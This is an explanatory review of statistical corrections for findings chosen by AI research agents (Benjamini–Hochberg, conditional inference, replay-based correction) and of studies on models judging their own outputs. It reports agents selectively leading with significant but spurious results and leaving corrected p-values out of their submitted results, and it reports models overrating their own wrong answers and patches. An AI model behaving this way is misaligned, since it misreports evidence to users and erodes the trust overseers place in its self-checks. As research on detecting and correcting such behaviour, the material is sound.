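The standard way to control the false discovery rate is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, published in 1995. With m hypotheses and a target rate q, the analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most kq/m, and reports the k hypotheses with the smallest p-values.

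Suppose an agent tests 200 hypotheses with a target of 5% false findings. The limit for the tenth smallest p-value is 10 × 0.05/200 = 0.0025. If that p-value is 0.0021 and no later one meets its own limit, the agent reports ten hypotheses. It includes the fourth even if its p-value of 0.0012 missed the stricter limit of 0.001. The reasoning is that if all 200 hypotheses were false, an average of 0.5 would have a p-value below 0.0025 by chance, which is 5% of the ten reported. The proof requires the p-values to be independent or positively related in a particular way.

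In the example with 1,000 hypotheses, the procedure would find about 14 of the 50 true ones, with fewer than one false finding on average, if the tests are independent and the true effects are equally strong. Testing each hypothesis at 0.05/1,000, which limits the chance of any false finding to 5%, would find only about five of the true ones. The uncorrected test finds 40, so a proposer that generates mostly false hypotheses makes the true ones harder to detect once the tests are corrected.

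### Intervals for the reported findings

Findings are usually reported with confidence intervals, and selecting which findings to report makes these intervals unreliable too. *False Discovery Rate–Adjusted Multiple Confidence Intervals for Selected Parameters* (Benjamini and Yekutieli, 2005) proposed controlling the false coverage rate, the average share of reported intervals that miss their true values. For a target rate of q, an analyst who reports R of m hypotheses should give each interval a confidence level of 1 − Rq/m.

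To keep the false coverage rate at 5%, an agent that reports ten of 200 hypotheses therefore needs 99.75% intervals. These extend 3.02 standard errors on either side of the estimate, compared with 1.96 for 95% intervals, so they are 54% wider. The agent would need a 99.975% interval if it reported only one hypothesis, but 95% intervals would be enough if it reported all 200, because it would have made no selection.

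The guarantee applies to the list as a whole, so the interval for the most striking finding may still miss its true value more than 5% of the time. The intervals are also centred on the original estimates, which are too large on average because of the winner's curse.

### Hypotheses that arrive one at a time

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure needs all the p-values at once, but a research agent usually has to decide about each hypothesis before it proposes the next. Online methods handle this with an error budget. In LORD, one such method, each test uses up part of the budget and each discovery restores some. The significance threshold therefore falls during a long run of tests without a discovery and rises after a discovery.

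Sargsyan (2025), in *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery*, wrote software that prevents an agent from testing a hypothesis without counting the test against the error budget. In a simulation with 2,000 hypotheses, 10% of them true, testing each at the 5% significance level gave a false discovery rate of 41%. LORD reduced this rate to 1.1%, well below the 5% target, but power fell from 64% to 29%.

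An error budget limits false positives only if the individual tests are valid. Sargsyan compared the software's permutation test with a common test for machine-learning models that treats overlapping parts of the data as independent. When there was no real difference, the permutation test gave a false positive 4.9% of the time and the common test 37%. When an agent tried five improvements to a model that classifies wines, the common test gave three p-values below 0.0001, small enough to pass even LORD's strict thresholds. The permutation test on separate data found none of the five significant, though the samples were small and one of the changes probably did help.

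The e-value version of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, called e-BH, works however the hypotheses depend on one another. It reports the k hypotheses with the largest e-values, where k is the largest number for which the k-th largest e-value is at least m/(kq). Reporting ten of 200 hypotheses at 5% therefore requires each of the ten to have an e-value of at least 400. Under the conversion with κ = 1/2, reaching 400 in a single test takes a p-value of about 0.0000016, compared with 0.0025 in the ordinary procedure. In this basic form, e-BH is thus better suited to hypotheses whose evidence builds up over several tests.

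Madras and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, tried e-BH on agents that look for patterns in the behaviour of other models, such as writing longer recipes for a dish in French than in English. They first ran five existing methods in which the agent simply judges whether it has found a pattern. After checking each claimed pattern with 100 new queries, they estimated that between 40% and nearly all of the claims were false, depending on the method. When they kept half of the queries for testing and applied a more powerful version of e-BH with a 10% target, the false discovery rate fell to about 10%, though it was higher on some tasks. The number of true discoveries also fell, by 36% on average.

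Part of that loss arises because e-BH needs a maximum number of hypotheses fixed in advance, and a generous maximum means every hypothesis needs stronger evidence. The researchers' own method, DISCO, instead uses the number the agent actually tested. This would be unsafe if the agent could adjust that number in response to detailed results. To prevent this, the standard version shows the part of the system that chooses hypotheses only rough categories of evidence, and it stops testing a hypothesis once its e-value reaches a preset limit or after a set number of rounds. DISCO made more true discoveries than comparable methods while staying within the 10% target on average.

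### Hypotheses that nobody recorded

All of these corrections depend on m, the number of hypotheses, and an incomplete record makes m too small. Suppose an agent tests 200 independent hypotheses, all of them false, and logs only the 20 with the smallest p-values. A user who applies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to the log compares the k-th smallest p-value with 0.05k/20, which is ten times too high. This is almost the same as applying the procedure to all 200 with a target false discovery rate of 50%, so the user will report at least one false finding in about 50% of such searches instead of 5%. If ten hypotheses pass, the user will also compute 97.5% confidence intervals for them instead of the correct 99.75% intervals.

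A complete log of tests still omits hypotheses that an agent dismissed after glancing at a chart, and software like Sargsyan's cannot count those. Splitting the data avoids this problem. If the agent explores one part of the data and submits 20 hypotheses for testing on the other, m is 20 no matter how many it considered while exploring, provided that the count includes the submitted hypotheses that failed.

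## Correcting a result when the same data were used twice

A user has to separate the data before the agent sees them. Often this is no longer possible because the agent has already searched every record and nobody can collect more. The user can still correct the reported result, but the drawbacks of doing so depend on how much the user knows about how the agent chose it.

### Allowing for every possible choice

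One remedy, called simultaneous inference, is to widen the confidence intervals enough that all of them contain their true values at once with the stated probability. In the job-training trial with 20 outcomes, intervals that extend 3.02 standard errors on either side of the estimate, instead of 1.96, contain all 20 true values in 95% of trials. Whichever outcome the agent reports, its interval is one of the 20, so it contains the true value at least 95% of the time.

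*Valid post-selection inference* (Berk, Brown and colleagues, 2013) extended this idea to regressions in which the analyst chooses the predictors after seeing the data. A coefficient's meaning depends on which other predictors are in the model. For example, younger people may be less likely than older people to buy a gadget, but more likely than older people with the same income. Ten possible predictors therefore give 5,120 different coefficients, and the method makes the intervals wide enough to cover all of them at once. The intervals then remain valid whether the model was picked by an algorithm, by a glance at a chart or in hindsight. None of the models has to be correct, but the method assumes normally distributed errors with equal variance. The extra width depends on how the predictors are correlated. As the number of predictors p grows, the width grows at a rate between √(log p) and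 √p.

To use this approach, the user must be able to list, without looking at the data, every result the agent might report on any dataset. This is feasible when the agent chooses among 20 outcomes or subsets of ten predictors, but hardly feasible when it can redefine outcomes, drop participants and write its own code.

### Allowing for the choice that was made

The alternative is conditional inference, which calculates error rates over only the datasets on which the agent would have made the same choice. Fithian, Sun and Taylor (2014), in *Optimal Inference After Model Selection*, state the principle as "The answer must be valid, given that the question was asked." They propose controlling the false-positive rate among the tests that researchers carry out. Suppose researchers test an effect only if its estimate is more than one standard error from zero. When there is no effect, 16% of the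 ordinary 5% tests they carry out give a false positive. Raising the cutoff from 1.96 to 2.41 standard errors brings this back to 5%.

The correction can be large. Suppose an agent reports an effect only if its z-score exceeds 1.96, and it reports one with a z-score of 2.2. If there is no effect, a z-score reaches 2.2 about 1.4% of the time, so the ordinary one-sided p-value is 0.014. But the agent reports only z-scores above 1.96, which occur 2.5% of the time when there is no effect. Of those, 0.0139/0.025, or 56%, are at least 2.2. The corrected p-value is therefore 0.56, so the result is no evidence of an effect.

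The table shows the same calculation for larger z-scores, with 95% confidence intervals in standard errors.

| z-score | Ordinary p | Corrected p | Ordinary interval | Conditional interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 0.014 | 0.56 | 0.2 to 4.2 | −13.2 to 3.7 |
| 3.0 | 0.0013 | 0.054 | 1.0 to 5.0 | −0.8 to 4.9 |
| 4.0 | 0.00003 | 0.0013 | 2.0 to 6.0 | 1.7 to 6.0 |

A result far above the threshold needs little correction because it would have passed in almost any repetition, but a result just above the threshold provides almost no evidence after correction.

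When the agent reports the best of several candidates, the correction uses the runner-up's score as the threshold the winner had to exceed. Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey developed this approach for choosing among policies, as *Inference conditional on selection* explains. Suppose the best of 20 outcomes has a z-score of 3. The corrected one-sided p-value is 0.0085 if the runner-up has a z-score of 1, but 0.72 if the runner-up has 2.9. The simultaneous approach multiplies the uncorrected p-value by 20, which gives 0.027 in both cases. Conditional inference therefore gives a smaller p-value than the simultaneous approach when the winner is clear, and a much larger one when the runner-up is close.

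The two approaches also give different guarantees. *Inference conditional on selection* reports a simulation in which one candidate has a true value of 4 standard errors and the rest have a true value of zero. Simultaneous 90% intervals contained the winner's true value 98% of the time overall, but only 81% of the time when a wrong candidate won, which is when someone would be adopting the wrong programme. The review recommends conditional inference for this reason, though it notes that the guarantee can be so strict that it leaves hardly any statistical power. A decision about one particular AI-generated finding needs the conditional guarantee, while the weaker, unconditional one is enough for monitoring the average error rate over many findings.

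Conditional inference works only if the user can write down the selection rule, so it can't handle a choice that came out of unrecorded exploration. In 2016 Lee, Sun and colleagues worked out the mathematics for the lasso, a regression method that drops predictors by setting their coefficients to zero. Other statisticians have since done the same for clustering and regression trees, but each new rule usually needs its own derivation.

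### Shorter conditional intervals

The interval for the z-score of 2.2 extends down to −13.2 because very negative effects are compatible with the data. An effect of −10 would almost never produce a z-score above 1.96, but if it did, the z-score would nearly always be just above 1.96, as 2.2 is. Kivaranovic and Leeb proved in 2021 that in many such problems the average width of these intervals is infinite.

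Andrews and colleagues also proposed a hybrid that combines the conditional interval with a simultaneous one. This limits the width but gives up the exact conditional guarantee. Data carving refines data splitting. The agent chooses using part of the data, then runs the final test on all of it, correcting only for the choice. Fithian and colleagues show that this gives more power than testing on the held-out part alone, and *Selective inference is easier with p-values* (2024) makes the correction using p-values. General software for data carving is still scarce.

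Recent methods add a little randomness to the choice, so that it uses up less of the evidence. Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*, pick a candidate with probability proportional to exp(score/(τσ)), where σ is the spread of the scores and τ sets the amount of randomness. To set τ, the user divides the most quality they are willing to give up, in units of σ, by the logarithm of the number of candidates. For a loss of at most 0.1σ with 20 candidates, τ is 0.1/log 20, or about 0.033. Because the formula gives the exact probability of each choice, the correction is straightforward. In their first example, the older conditional intervals were about six times as long as the new ones, and the randomised choice was nearly as good as always taking the top scorer.

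*Inference after selection on randomized p-values* (Perry and Witten, 2026) gives a method that requires only the p-values. In the simplest version, the user takes the square root of the p-value, multiplies it by a random number between 0 and 1 to get a second value, and tosses a coin to decide which value to use for selection and which for testing. If there is no effect and the original p-value is sound, the two values are independent. For example, a p-value of 0.0004 gives 0.02 and a smaller second value, so the result passes both selection and testing at the 5% level.

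For results reported only because p was at most 0.05, this method has the same overall power as the ordinary conditional test, which requires p to be at most 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. It has advantages in other problems, such as choosing the best of several candidates. Neither method can correct a finished analysis in which the agent simply took the top result, because the randomness must be present when the choice is made.

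### Learning the selection rule by replaying the agent

Nobody can write down a language model's selection rule, but the user can run the model again and see what it chooses. *Inference after black box selection* (2019) had already estimated selection probabilities for procedures too complicated to analyse. According to Gunsilius and colleagues, that approach assumes that the choice depends on the data only through a summary the analyst specifies, whereas a coding agent can react to anything in the files it reads. Their method, from November 2026, needs only the p-value of the reported analysis and the probability that the agent would choose that analysis again.

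If there is no effect and the test is sound, the analysis gives a p-value of at most u with probability u. Bayes' rule then gives the corresponding probability among the datasets on which the agent chooses this analysis:

P(p ≤ u | chosen) = P(p ≤ u) × P(chosen | p ≤ u) / P(chosen) = u × λ(u)

The selection multiplier, λ(u), is the probability that the agent chooses the analysis given that its p-value is at most u, divided by the overall probability that it chooses the analysis. The corrected p-value is p × λ(p), where p is the reported p-value. If the agent ignores the results when choosing, the multiplier is 1 and the p-value needs no correction. In the example with the z-score of 2.2, the agent reports the analysis only when its one-sided p-value is below 0.025. The multiplier is therefore 1/0.025 = 40, and the corrected p-value is 0.014 × 40 = 0.56.

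The agent described earlier reports its first analysis with probability 1 − p and otherwise reports a second one. It chooses the first analysis half the time overall. When p is at most u, the average of p is u/2, so the agent chooses the first analysis with probability 1 − u/2. The multiplier is therefore (1 − u/2)/(1/2) = 2 − u, and the corrected p-value is p(2 − p) = 2p − p². A reported 0.05 becomes 0.0975, which matches the 9.75% false-positive rate of the uncorrected test. A reported p-value has to be about 0.025 or less to be significant at 5% after correction.

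To estimate the multiplier for a real agent, the user follows these steps:

1. Run the agent once on the full data, save the program for its chosen analysis, and have it describe its statistical model and null hypothesis.
2. Draw many random subsamples without replacement, for example 200 of 2,000 participants.
3. Run the saved program on each subsample, and sort the subsamples by whether their p-value is at most the original one or larger.
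4. Start a fresh copy of the agent on subsamples from both groups, with the original prompt, and record how often it chooses the same analysis.
5. Compute the corrected p-value as p·a₁ / (p·a₁ + (1 − p)·a₀), where a₁ is the share of replays that choose the same analysis in the group with small p-values and a₀ is the share in the other group.

The formula in the last step is p × λ(p) with the overall selection probability written as p·a₁ + (1 − p)·a₀. The sorting comes before the replays because running a saved program takes almost no time. In some of the experiments, the agent took up to 157,000 times as long to choose an analysis as the program took to run. A pilot batch can show how to divide the replays between the two groups, and dividing them this way cut the number of replays needed by a factor of three to five.

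The replays also have to look like ordinary use. Sampling with replacement would create duplicate records that an agent might detect. In early experiments, the documentation gave a different sample size from the file, and agents spent part of their analysis trying to reconcile the two. The researchers therefore changed the documentation to match each subsample.

### Error rates and power after correction

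Gunsilius and colleagues first tested the correction on a known selection rule. A program chose the smallest of six p-values 80% of the time and a random one otherwise. Without correction, this rule would give 22% false positives. With 100 replays in each group, the corrected rate was 4.2%, and the correction led to the same decision as the exact formula in 98% of datasets. With 1,000 replays, the rate was 6.0%. In another check, GPT-6-Luna followed assigned rules for choosing among 108 regressions. Under the most selective rule, correcting with replays raised a p-value from 0.026 to 0.37, close to the exact value of 0.35.

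The harder test used the simulated employment trials in which four agents had reported significant findings 54 to 98% of the time when there was no real effect. The researchers applied the correction to GPT-6-Luna, the agent with the highest rate. They ran the same test on three published studies on a workplace wellness programme, financial information for mothers and consumers' ethical choices, shuffling the treatment or inventing one so that it had no effect. They also added real effects on employment to some of the simulated trials. The table shows the percentage of findings that were significant at the 5% level.

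| Data | Datasets | Agent's own p-value | After replay correction | Test fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated trial, no effect | 99 | 98.0 | 5.1 | – |
| Published studies, no effect | 102 | 97.1 | 5.9 | – |
| Programme raises employment by 6.2 points | 99 | 100.0 | 49.5 | 78.8 |
| Programme raises employment by 9.6 points | 99 | 100.0 | 87.9 | 99.0 |

Because the corrected p-value was estimated from a limited number of replays, a finding counted as significant after correction only if the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval for that p-value was below 0.05.

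The 5.1% is five findings out of 99, so the true rate could be from about 2% to 11%. In 19 of the 99 datasets, no replay chose the original analysis again. For those, the procedure had no estimate and treated the finding as not significant, which helps to keep the error rate down. Replays chose the original analysis far more often when its p-value was no larger than the original (10.1% of the time) than when it was larger (0.31%). The median multiplier was 19, so a p-value of 0.01 would typically become 0.19.

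The loss of power is smaller than it looks, because the test fixed in advance was already set to the outcome the programme affected, while the agent had to find that outcome. With the smaller effect, the agent reported an outcome the programme did not affect in 12 of 99 datasets. When Gunsilius and colleagues ran the agents' chosen analyses on new data with the same effect, 67.9% were significant. Splitting the records evenly would cut the power of the fixed test from 79% to about 50%, even if the agent always picked the right outcome from its half. Replaying therefore probably does at least as well as an even split, though the researchers did not compare the two.

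Replaying also costs more than splitting. Most of these tests used 240 replays for each finding, and those behind the 5.1% figure used 640. At the $1.68 per run that Miao and colleagues paid for their agents, 240 replays would cost about $400.

### The immigration and minimum-wage results

In the immigration survey, GPT-6-Luna had reported that people in countries with more immigrants were less supportive of government help for the unemployed (p = 0.012). The researchers reran the agent on 1,000 random sets of 16 of the 46 countries. It chose the same analysis in 79 of 500 replays in the group with small p-values and in 32 of 500 in the other group. The formula gives a corrected p-value of 0.0123 × 0.158 / (0.0123 × 0.158 + 0.9877 × 0.064), or about 0.030. The upper bound was also below 0.05, so the finding remained significant even after accounting for the agent's tendency to choose this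 analysis more often when its p-value was small.

Miao and colleagues proposed a different check, the m-value, which measures how extreme a result is among all the analyses that agents with different beliefs try on the same data. Here it was 0.23, so the result was not unusually extreme. The m-value can't detect this kind of selection because all the agents, whatever their assigned beliefs, leaned towards the same significant result. It also depends on which beliefs the user assigns, and newer models may ignore those beliefs.

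GPT-6-Luna was asked to lead with the "most statistically compelling finding" from the minimum-wage data, and it reported that the rise in New Jersey's minimum wage added about three employees per restaurant. The researchers reran GPT-6-Luna and three stronger models about 3,000 times each on subsamples of 150 of the 410 restaurants.

| Agent | Original p | Same choice, small p (%) | Same choice, larger p (%) | Multiplier | Corrected p | Upper bound |
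|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 0.025 | 12.6 | 7.2 | 1.72 | 0.043 | 0.052 |
| GPT-6.1-Terra | 0.028 | 23.4 | 12.7 | 1.79 | 0.051 | 0.058 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 0.027 | 18.1 | 8.9 | 1.98 | 0.053 | 0.062 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.041 | 90.2 | 90.4 | 1.00 | 0.041 | 0.042 |

None of the three GPT findings remained significant once the researchers allowed for the limited number of replays. Claude Sonnet 5.5 chose the same analysis about 90% of the time whatever the result, so its p-value needed no correction. In 97% of its replays, it declined to lead with the most compelling finding. On the full data, it explained that picking the smallest p-value from about 30 looks would overstate the evidence. This illustrates that the correction depends on how much the results influence an agent's choice of analysis, not on how many analyses it runs.

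Sonnet's multiplier of 1 may still be too reassuring. Sonnet named Card and Krueger, who conducted the original study, in 19% of its replays, and a model that remembers a famous study may copy its analysis. Replaying the agent can't show whether Card and Krueger chose that analysis partly for its results. Disguising the data barely changed the multiplier (1.01), but Sonnet still named them in 11% of those replays. Sonnet also isn't immune to selection in general, since it reported significant findings in 74% of the simulated trials without an effect.

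### Why agents' own corrections fail

Agents often correct their p-values for multiple testing without being asked. In the minimum-wage analysis, GPT-6.1-Sol counted the 26 specifications it had run and applied Holm's correction, which multiplied its p-value of 0.027 by 26 to give 0.70. The replay correction gave 0.053.

A correction for 26 tests is valid only if those 26 were the only analyses the agent could have reported on any dataset. But the agent's list depended on the data. Sol counted between 6 and 194 tests on subsamples, and between 12 and 1,252 when the researchers shuffled the states across the full dataset. Between 25% and 36% of its replays reported an analysis that was not among the original 26. Correcting for 26 tests is already enough to make the finding non-significant. A valid list would need to include at least the 129 distinct analyses that the replays reported, and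 multiplying the p-value of 0.027 by 38 already raises it to 1.

Even when the list of analyses is complete, the standard correction applies the same factor to each one. With two analyses, it doubles the p-value. In the example where the agent reports the first analysis with probability 1 − p, doubling is about right for the first, whose multiplier is 1.95 at p = 0.05, but too much for the second, whose p-value doesn't affect which analysis is reported. Doubling can also be far too little. If an agent normally reports analysis A and switches to B only when B's p-value is at most 0.05, the multiplier for B at that value is 20. Doubling still controls the average error rate over everything this agent reports, but it leaves the reports of B unreliable.

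In the simulated trials without an effect, GPT-6-Luna corrected only 58% of its significant findings, while the other three agents corrected nearly all of theirs. The agents gave the corrected p-value in the opening of their reports for only 7 to 25% of significant findings, depending on the agent, and never submitted it as their result.

An agent that corrects for multiple tests can lose real effects. Sol reported the same analysis on 49 simulated datasets with a real effect. It corrected for 18 tests in 40 of these runs and made no correction in the other nine, and 30 of the 49 findings stayed significant. With a conditional correction, calibrated on runs without an effect in which Sol had reported that same analysis, 39 stayed significant.

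### When the replay correction can be trusted

The method assumes that the agent selects in much the same way on a subsample as on the full data, so that the multiplier on subsamples is at least as large as on the full data. This can fail when other analyses have real effects. An effect 3 standard errors from zero among 2,000 participants is only about 0.95 standard errors from zero among 200, so a rival finding that the agent would be likely to choose in the full data may go unnoticed in the replays. More replays would only estimate the wrong multiplier more precisely. The tests without any effect can't reveal this problem because they contain no real rival effects. In 13 of the trials with a real effect on employment, the agent reported an outcome without an effect, and the published percentages imply that none of these findings survived the correction. This is only a little evidence, because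 with 13 cases the true error rate could still exceed 20%.

Subsamples also resemble the dataset that led the agent to its choice. In the theory, this influence disappears as the subsamples become a vanishing fraction of the data, but the immigration replays used 16 of 46 countries. At that fraction, even for an analysis that the agent chooses on half of all datasets, the theory guarantees only that selection rates in the replays are within about 35 percentage points of those on fresh data. This is a worst-case bound, so the actual distortion may be much smaller, but the rates being compared, 16% and 6%, differ by only 10 points.

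The agent also has to choose the same analysis often enough for the replays to give an estimate. If it does so once in a thousand replays, a few hundred will probably give none. Such rare repetition is likely with a request such as "find me something interesting" and less likely with a prompt that fixes the outcome and the population. The user can check how often the agent repeats the analysis by running it only 20 times on the full data. In the immigration study, 13 of 20 such runs led with the original analysis.

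Each replayed agent describes its own analysis and then judges whether it matches the original, so the method relies on truthful reports and accurate matching. Missed matches mostly waste replays if they are equally common in both groups, but false matches can make the corrected p-value much too small. With the average match rates from the simulated trials, 10.1% and 0.31%, the correction raises a p-value of 0.01 to 0.25. If the agent also wrongly declared a match in 2% of the replays that didn't match, the corrected p-value would be only 0.05. For the minimum-wage data, a separate model judged the matches for the GPT agents and Sonnet, which is a sensible precaution in any serious use.

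The matching ignores how the agent calculates standard errors, because the method assumes that each analysis has one fixed way of computing its p-value. An agent that tries several kinds of standard error and keeps the most favourable one can therefore still inflate its result. The method also needs independent units to sample, such as people or whole villages, so it does not yet cover time series or spatial data.

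Finally, the prompt must not depend on the data. If a user reads the first answer, asks the agent to look at women only, and reports the result, the user has made part of the selection. Replaying the second prompt would treat the focus on women as fixed in advance, so the correction would be too small. A user who expects to need a replay should write one complete prompt before seeing any results, save it with the model version and all the files, and run the replays before the provider changes or withdraws the model.

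## Asking a model to judge its own output

Replaying an agent corrects for how it chose an analysis, but the analysis must still be sound. Many AI systems have a model judge whether its own answer, program or hypothesis is right, without using a statistical test. This practice, called self-verification, usually adds no new data, so it is informative only if the model accepts its right answers more often than its wrong ones.

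### What acceptance is worth

Suppose 60% of a model's answers are right, and the model accepts 95% of the right ones when it checks them. If it also accepts 10% of the wrong ones, then out of every 100 answers it accepts 57 right ones and 4 wrong ones, so 93% of the accepted answers are right. If it instead accepts 50% of the wrong ones, it accepts 20 wrong answers along with the 57 right ones, and only 74% of the accepted answers are right.

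By Bayes' rule, the odds that an accepted answer is right equal the odds before the check multiplied by a/b, where a is the share of right answers the judge accepts and b is the share of wrong answers it accepts. Here the odds start at 60 to 40, or 1.5. A judge that accepts 95% of right answers raises them to 14.25 if it accepts 10% of wrong answers, but only to 2.85 if it accepts 50%.

*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean et al., 2026) measured these rates for Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model, on 7,227 trivia questions. The table compares Gemma's rates, in percentages, with those of the two invented judges.

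| Judge | Right before the check | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Right if accepted | Right if rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 60 | 95 | 10 | 93 | 8 |
| Lenient | 60 | 95 | 50 | 74 | 13 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 75.5 | 98 | 68 | 82 | 16 |

When Gemma accepts its own answer, a user's confidence in that answer should rise by only about 6 percentage points. A rejection is much more informative, since a rejected answer has only a 16% chance of being right, but Gemma rejects only about 9% of its answers.

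The share of correct verdicts is a poor guide to a judge's value. If 90% of the answers are right, a judge that accepts everything is correct 90% of the time but adds no information. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) instead uses "verifier gain", the accuracy of accepted answers minus the accuracy of all answers. Verifier gain is 33 points for the strict judge above, 14 for the lenient one and 6 for Gemma. In the paper's tests of 37 models on nine benchmarks, models gained least when they checked their own answers. More accurate models did not gain more, partly because they accepted a larger share of their own wrong answers. Some of these models also check their work unprompted while solving a problem, which leaves fewer errors for a separate check to find. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of answers from Qwen3 models but in 1 to 2% of those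 from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models.

### Why a model misses its own errors

A model proposes a wrong answer only if it rates that answer above the alternatives. If the same model then judges the answer, it will probably rate it highly again. In the extreme case, the model proposes the answer to which it assigns the highest probability and then judges it by that same probability, so it never finds a better one.

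Kumaran and colleagues argue that models can detect some of their own errors because judging a finished answer involves partly different computation from producing it. They compare this to a person who can't recall a name but recognises that a suggested one is wrong. When Gemma gave a wrong answer, its stated confidence predicted whether it would accept that answer, and its internal activations just after the answer predicted this better. The probability it had assigned to the answer's words did not predict acceptance. Gemma was still worse at telling right answers from its own wrong ones than from plausible wrong answers that the researchers supplied.

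A model may accept its own wrong answers because it is lenient towards all answers, or because the errors are hard for any judge to spot. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) separated these explanations from a model's particular weakness for its own errors. Six small vision-language models answered questions about medical images. Each model then judged wrong answers from all six, in a fresh context and without being told which model had written them. In a regression that adjusted for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were, the odds that a judge accepted a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high if the answer was its own. At those ratios, a judge that accepts half of other models' errors would accept about 70 to 90% of its own.

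Hiding the answer from the judge doesn't solve this problem. When the models answered the question again without seeing their earlier wrong answer, they made the same error or a compatible one 79% of the time.

Stronger models can have the same weakness. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of advanced mathematics, Gemini 2.5 Pro caught a smaller share of errors in its own solutions than in those of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4. Claude Sonnet 4 marked most steps as correct whichever model had written them, so its leniency depended little on authorship.

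### Skill, self-preference and self-attribution

A model may rate its own work highly for three reasons. The work may be good, and the model may be able to recognise that. The model may show self-preference, favouring its own text over equally good text from others. Or it may show self-attribution bias, rating the same item higher when it appears as the model's own earlier work.

To measure skill, researchers need answers they know to be correct or incorrect. Measuring self-preference requires an outside estimate of quality, because a model that rates its own answers above another model's may in fact write better answers. To measure self-attribution, researchers present the same item in different ways.

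*Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures self-preference as how often a judge prefers its own answers minus how often a "gold" judgment, which combines the verdicts of three other models, prefers them. Comparing two models' preferences directly can be misleading. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct preferred its own answers to those of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct 52.3% of the time, while Llama preferred Qwen's answers 50.0% of the time. That gap alone would suggest that Qwen favours itself, but the gold judgment preferred Qwen's answers 54.5% of the time, so by that standard Qwen slightly underrated itself. On a sample of 100 comparisons, the gold judgment agreed with human annotators 74% of the time.

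A lack of skill can look like self-preference on this measure. The smallest Qwen2.5 model, with half a billion parameters, had a self-preference of 41.7 points when compared with the much larger Llama model. But a judge that picks at random gives its own answers a win rate of 50%. If those answers deserve to win only 8% of the time, the judge scores 42 points for self-preference despite having none. The finding that larger models are less biased may therefore partly reflect their greater skill.

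Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, use a regression that allows for differences in skill and strictness. In simplified form, it is

judge's score = δ + β × human score + γ × own + error

where "own" is 1 if the judge wrote the answer and 0 otherwise. The constant δ captures how generous the judge is, β captures how closely its scores follow human ones, and γ is the self-preference. The full version adds a term for answers from the same model family.

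Suppose β is 0.8, the self-preference γ is 0.25 and δ is zero. If the judge's own answers deserve 0.4 and a rival's deserve 0.7, the judge gives them 0.57 and 0.56, so the raw gap is 0.01, far below the self-preference. If the judge's answers deserve 0.7 and the rival's 0.4, the scores are 0.81 and 0.32, and the raw gap is 0.49, almost twice the self-preference.

Spiliopoulou and colleagues applied this regression to nine models' answers to 596 prompts, with three human ratings per answer. Self-preference was positive for the GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, close to zero for two older Claude models, and negative for Llama 3 8B. If the human ratings are noisy, the regression adjusts for too little of the real difference in quality, and the rest may appear as self-preference.

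A third approach compares answers of nearly equal quality. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) first excluded judges that could not reliably pick the better of two clearly different answers. They then measured how often each remaining judge chose its own answer over one that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored within 0.25 points of it on a ten-point scale. From this they subtracted a baseline taken from comparisons without the judge's own answers. Across 20 models, more capable models often did not show less self-preference, and sometimes showed more. Asking the judge to compare the answers on separate dimensions, such as accuracy and clarity, reduced the bias by 31.5% on average. However, GPT-5's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores for the same answer differed by more than 0.25 points about half the time, so many of the paired answers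 probably weren't equal in quality.

A model's preference for its own unlabeled output may disappear when the text carries no trace of its style. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), ten models each chose sets of 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200, and all ten rated the sets on a seven-point scale. Kimi K2.6 rated its own sets 1.09 points above the others, but nearly every other judge also rated them highly. After the researchers adjusted for the quality of each model's choices and the severity of each judge, self-preference averaged 0.003 points among the eight judges whose scores meaningfully differed between sets. Self-preference varied considerably between judges, so a particular model could still favor its own sets even though the average was near zero.

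### The same code in a different turn

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on their own work. In one experiment, a model wrote patches, or proposed code changes, for real software problems and rated how likely each was to be correct. The researchers ran the project's tests to find out which patches worked. They compared three ways of asking for the rating:

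- In a fresh context, the user presents the patch without any sign that the model wrote it.
- In the same turn, the model writes the patch and rates it in a single response.
- In the previous-turn format, the patch appears as the model's earlier response, and the user asks for a rating as a follow-up.

They used the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well the ratings separated working patches from failing ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, counting ties as half. A perfect judge scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5.

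When GPT-5 rated its own patches, the AUROC was 0.99 in a fresh context, 0.92 in the previous-turn format and 0.89 in the same turn. In the same turn, GPT-5 rated a failing patch above a working one in about 11 of every 100 pairs, compared with 1 in a fresh context. Ratings rose more for failing patches than for working ones, so the bias was largest where accuracy mattered most. In a related experiment on risky code, giving a model more room to reason did not consistently reduce the bias.

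The format had no such effect when Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches, with an AUROC of 0.99 in both the same-turn and previous-turn formats. A developer may therefore miss the problem by testing a judge on a fixed collection of other models' code, measuring 0.99, and then deploying the judge on its own code, where it does worse. The experiments used short exchanges, so the size of the effect in long agent sessions is unknown.

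A fresh context is an easy remedy for self-attribution, but it doesn't give the judge knowledge that the proposer lacked. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had separate agents review patches written by agents built on the same model. They used 100 harder software tasks, which typically required changes to several files.

| Model | Predicted success | Actual success | AUROC |
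|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
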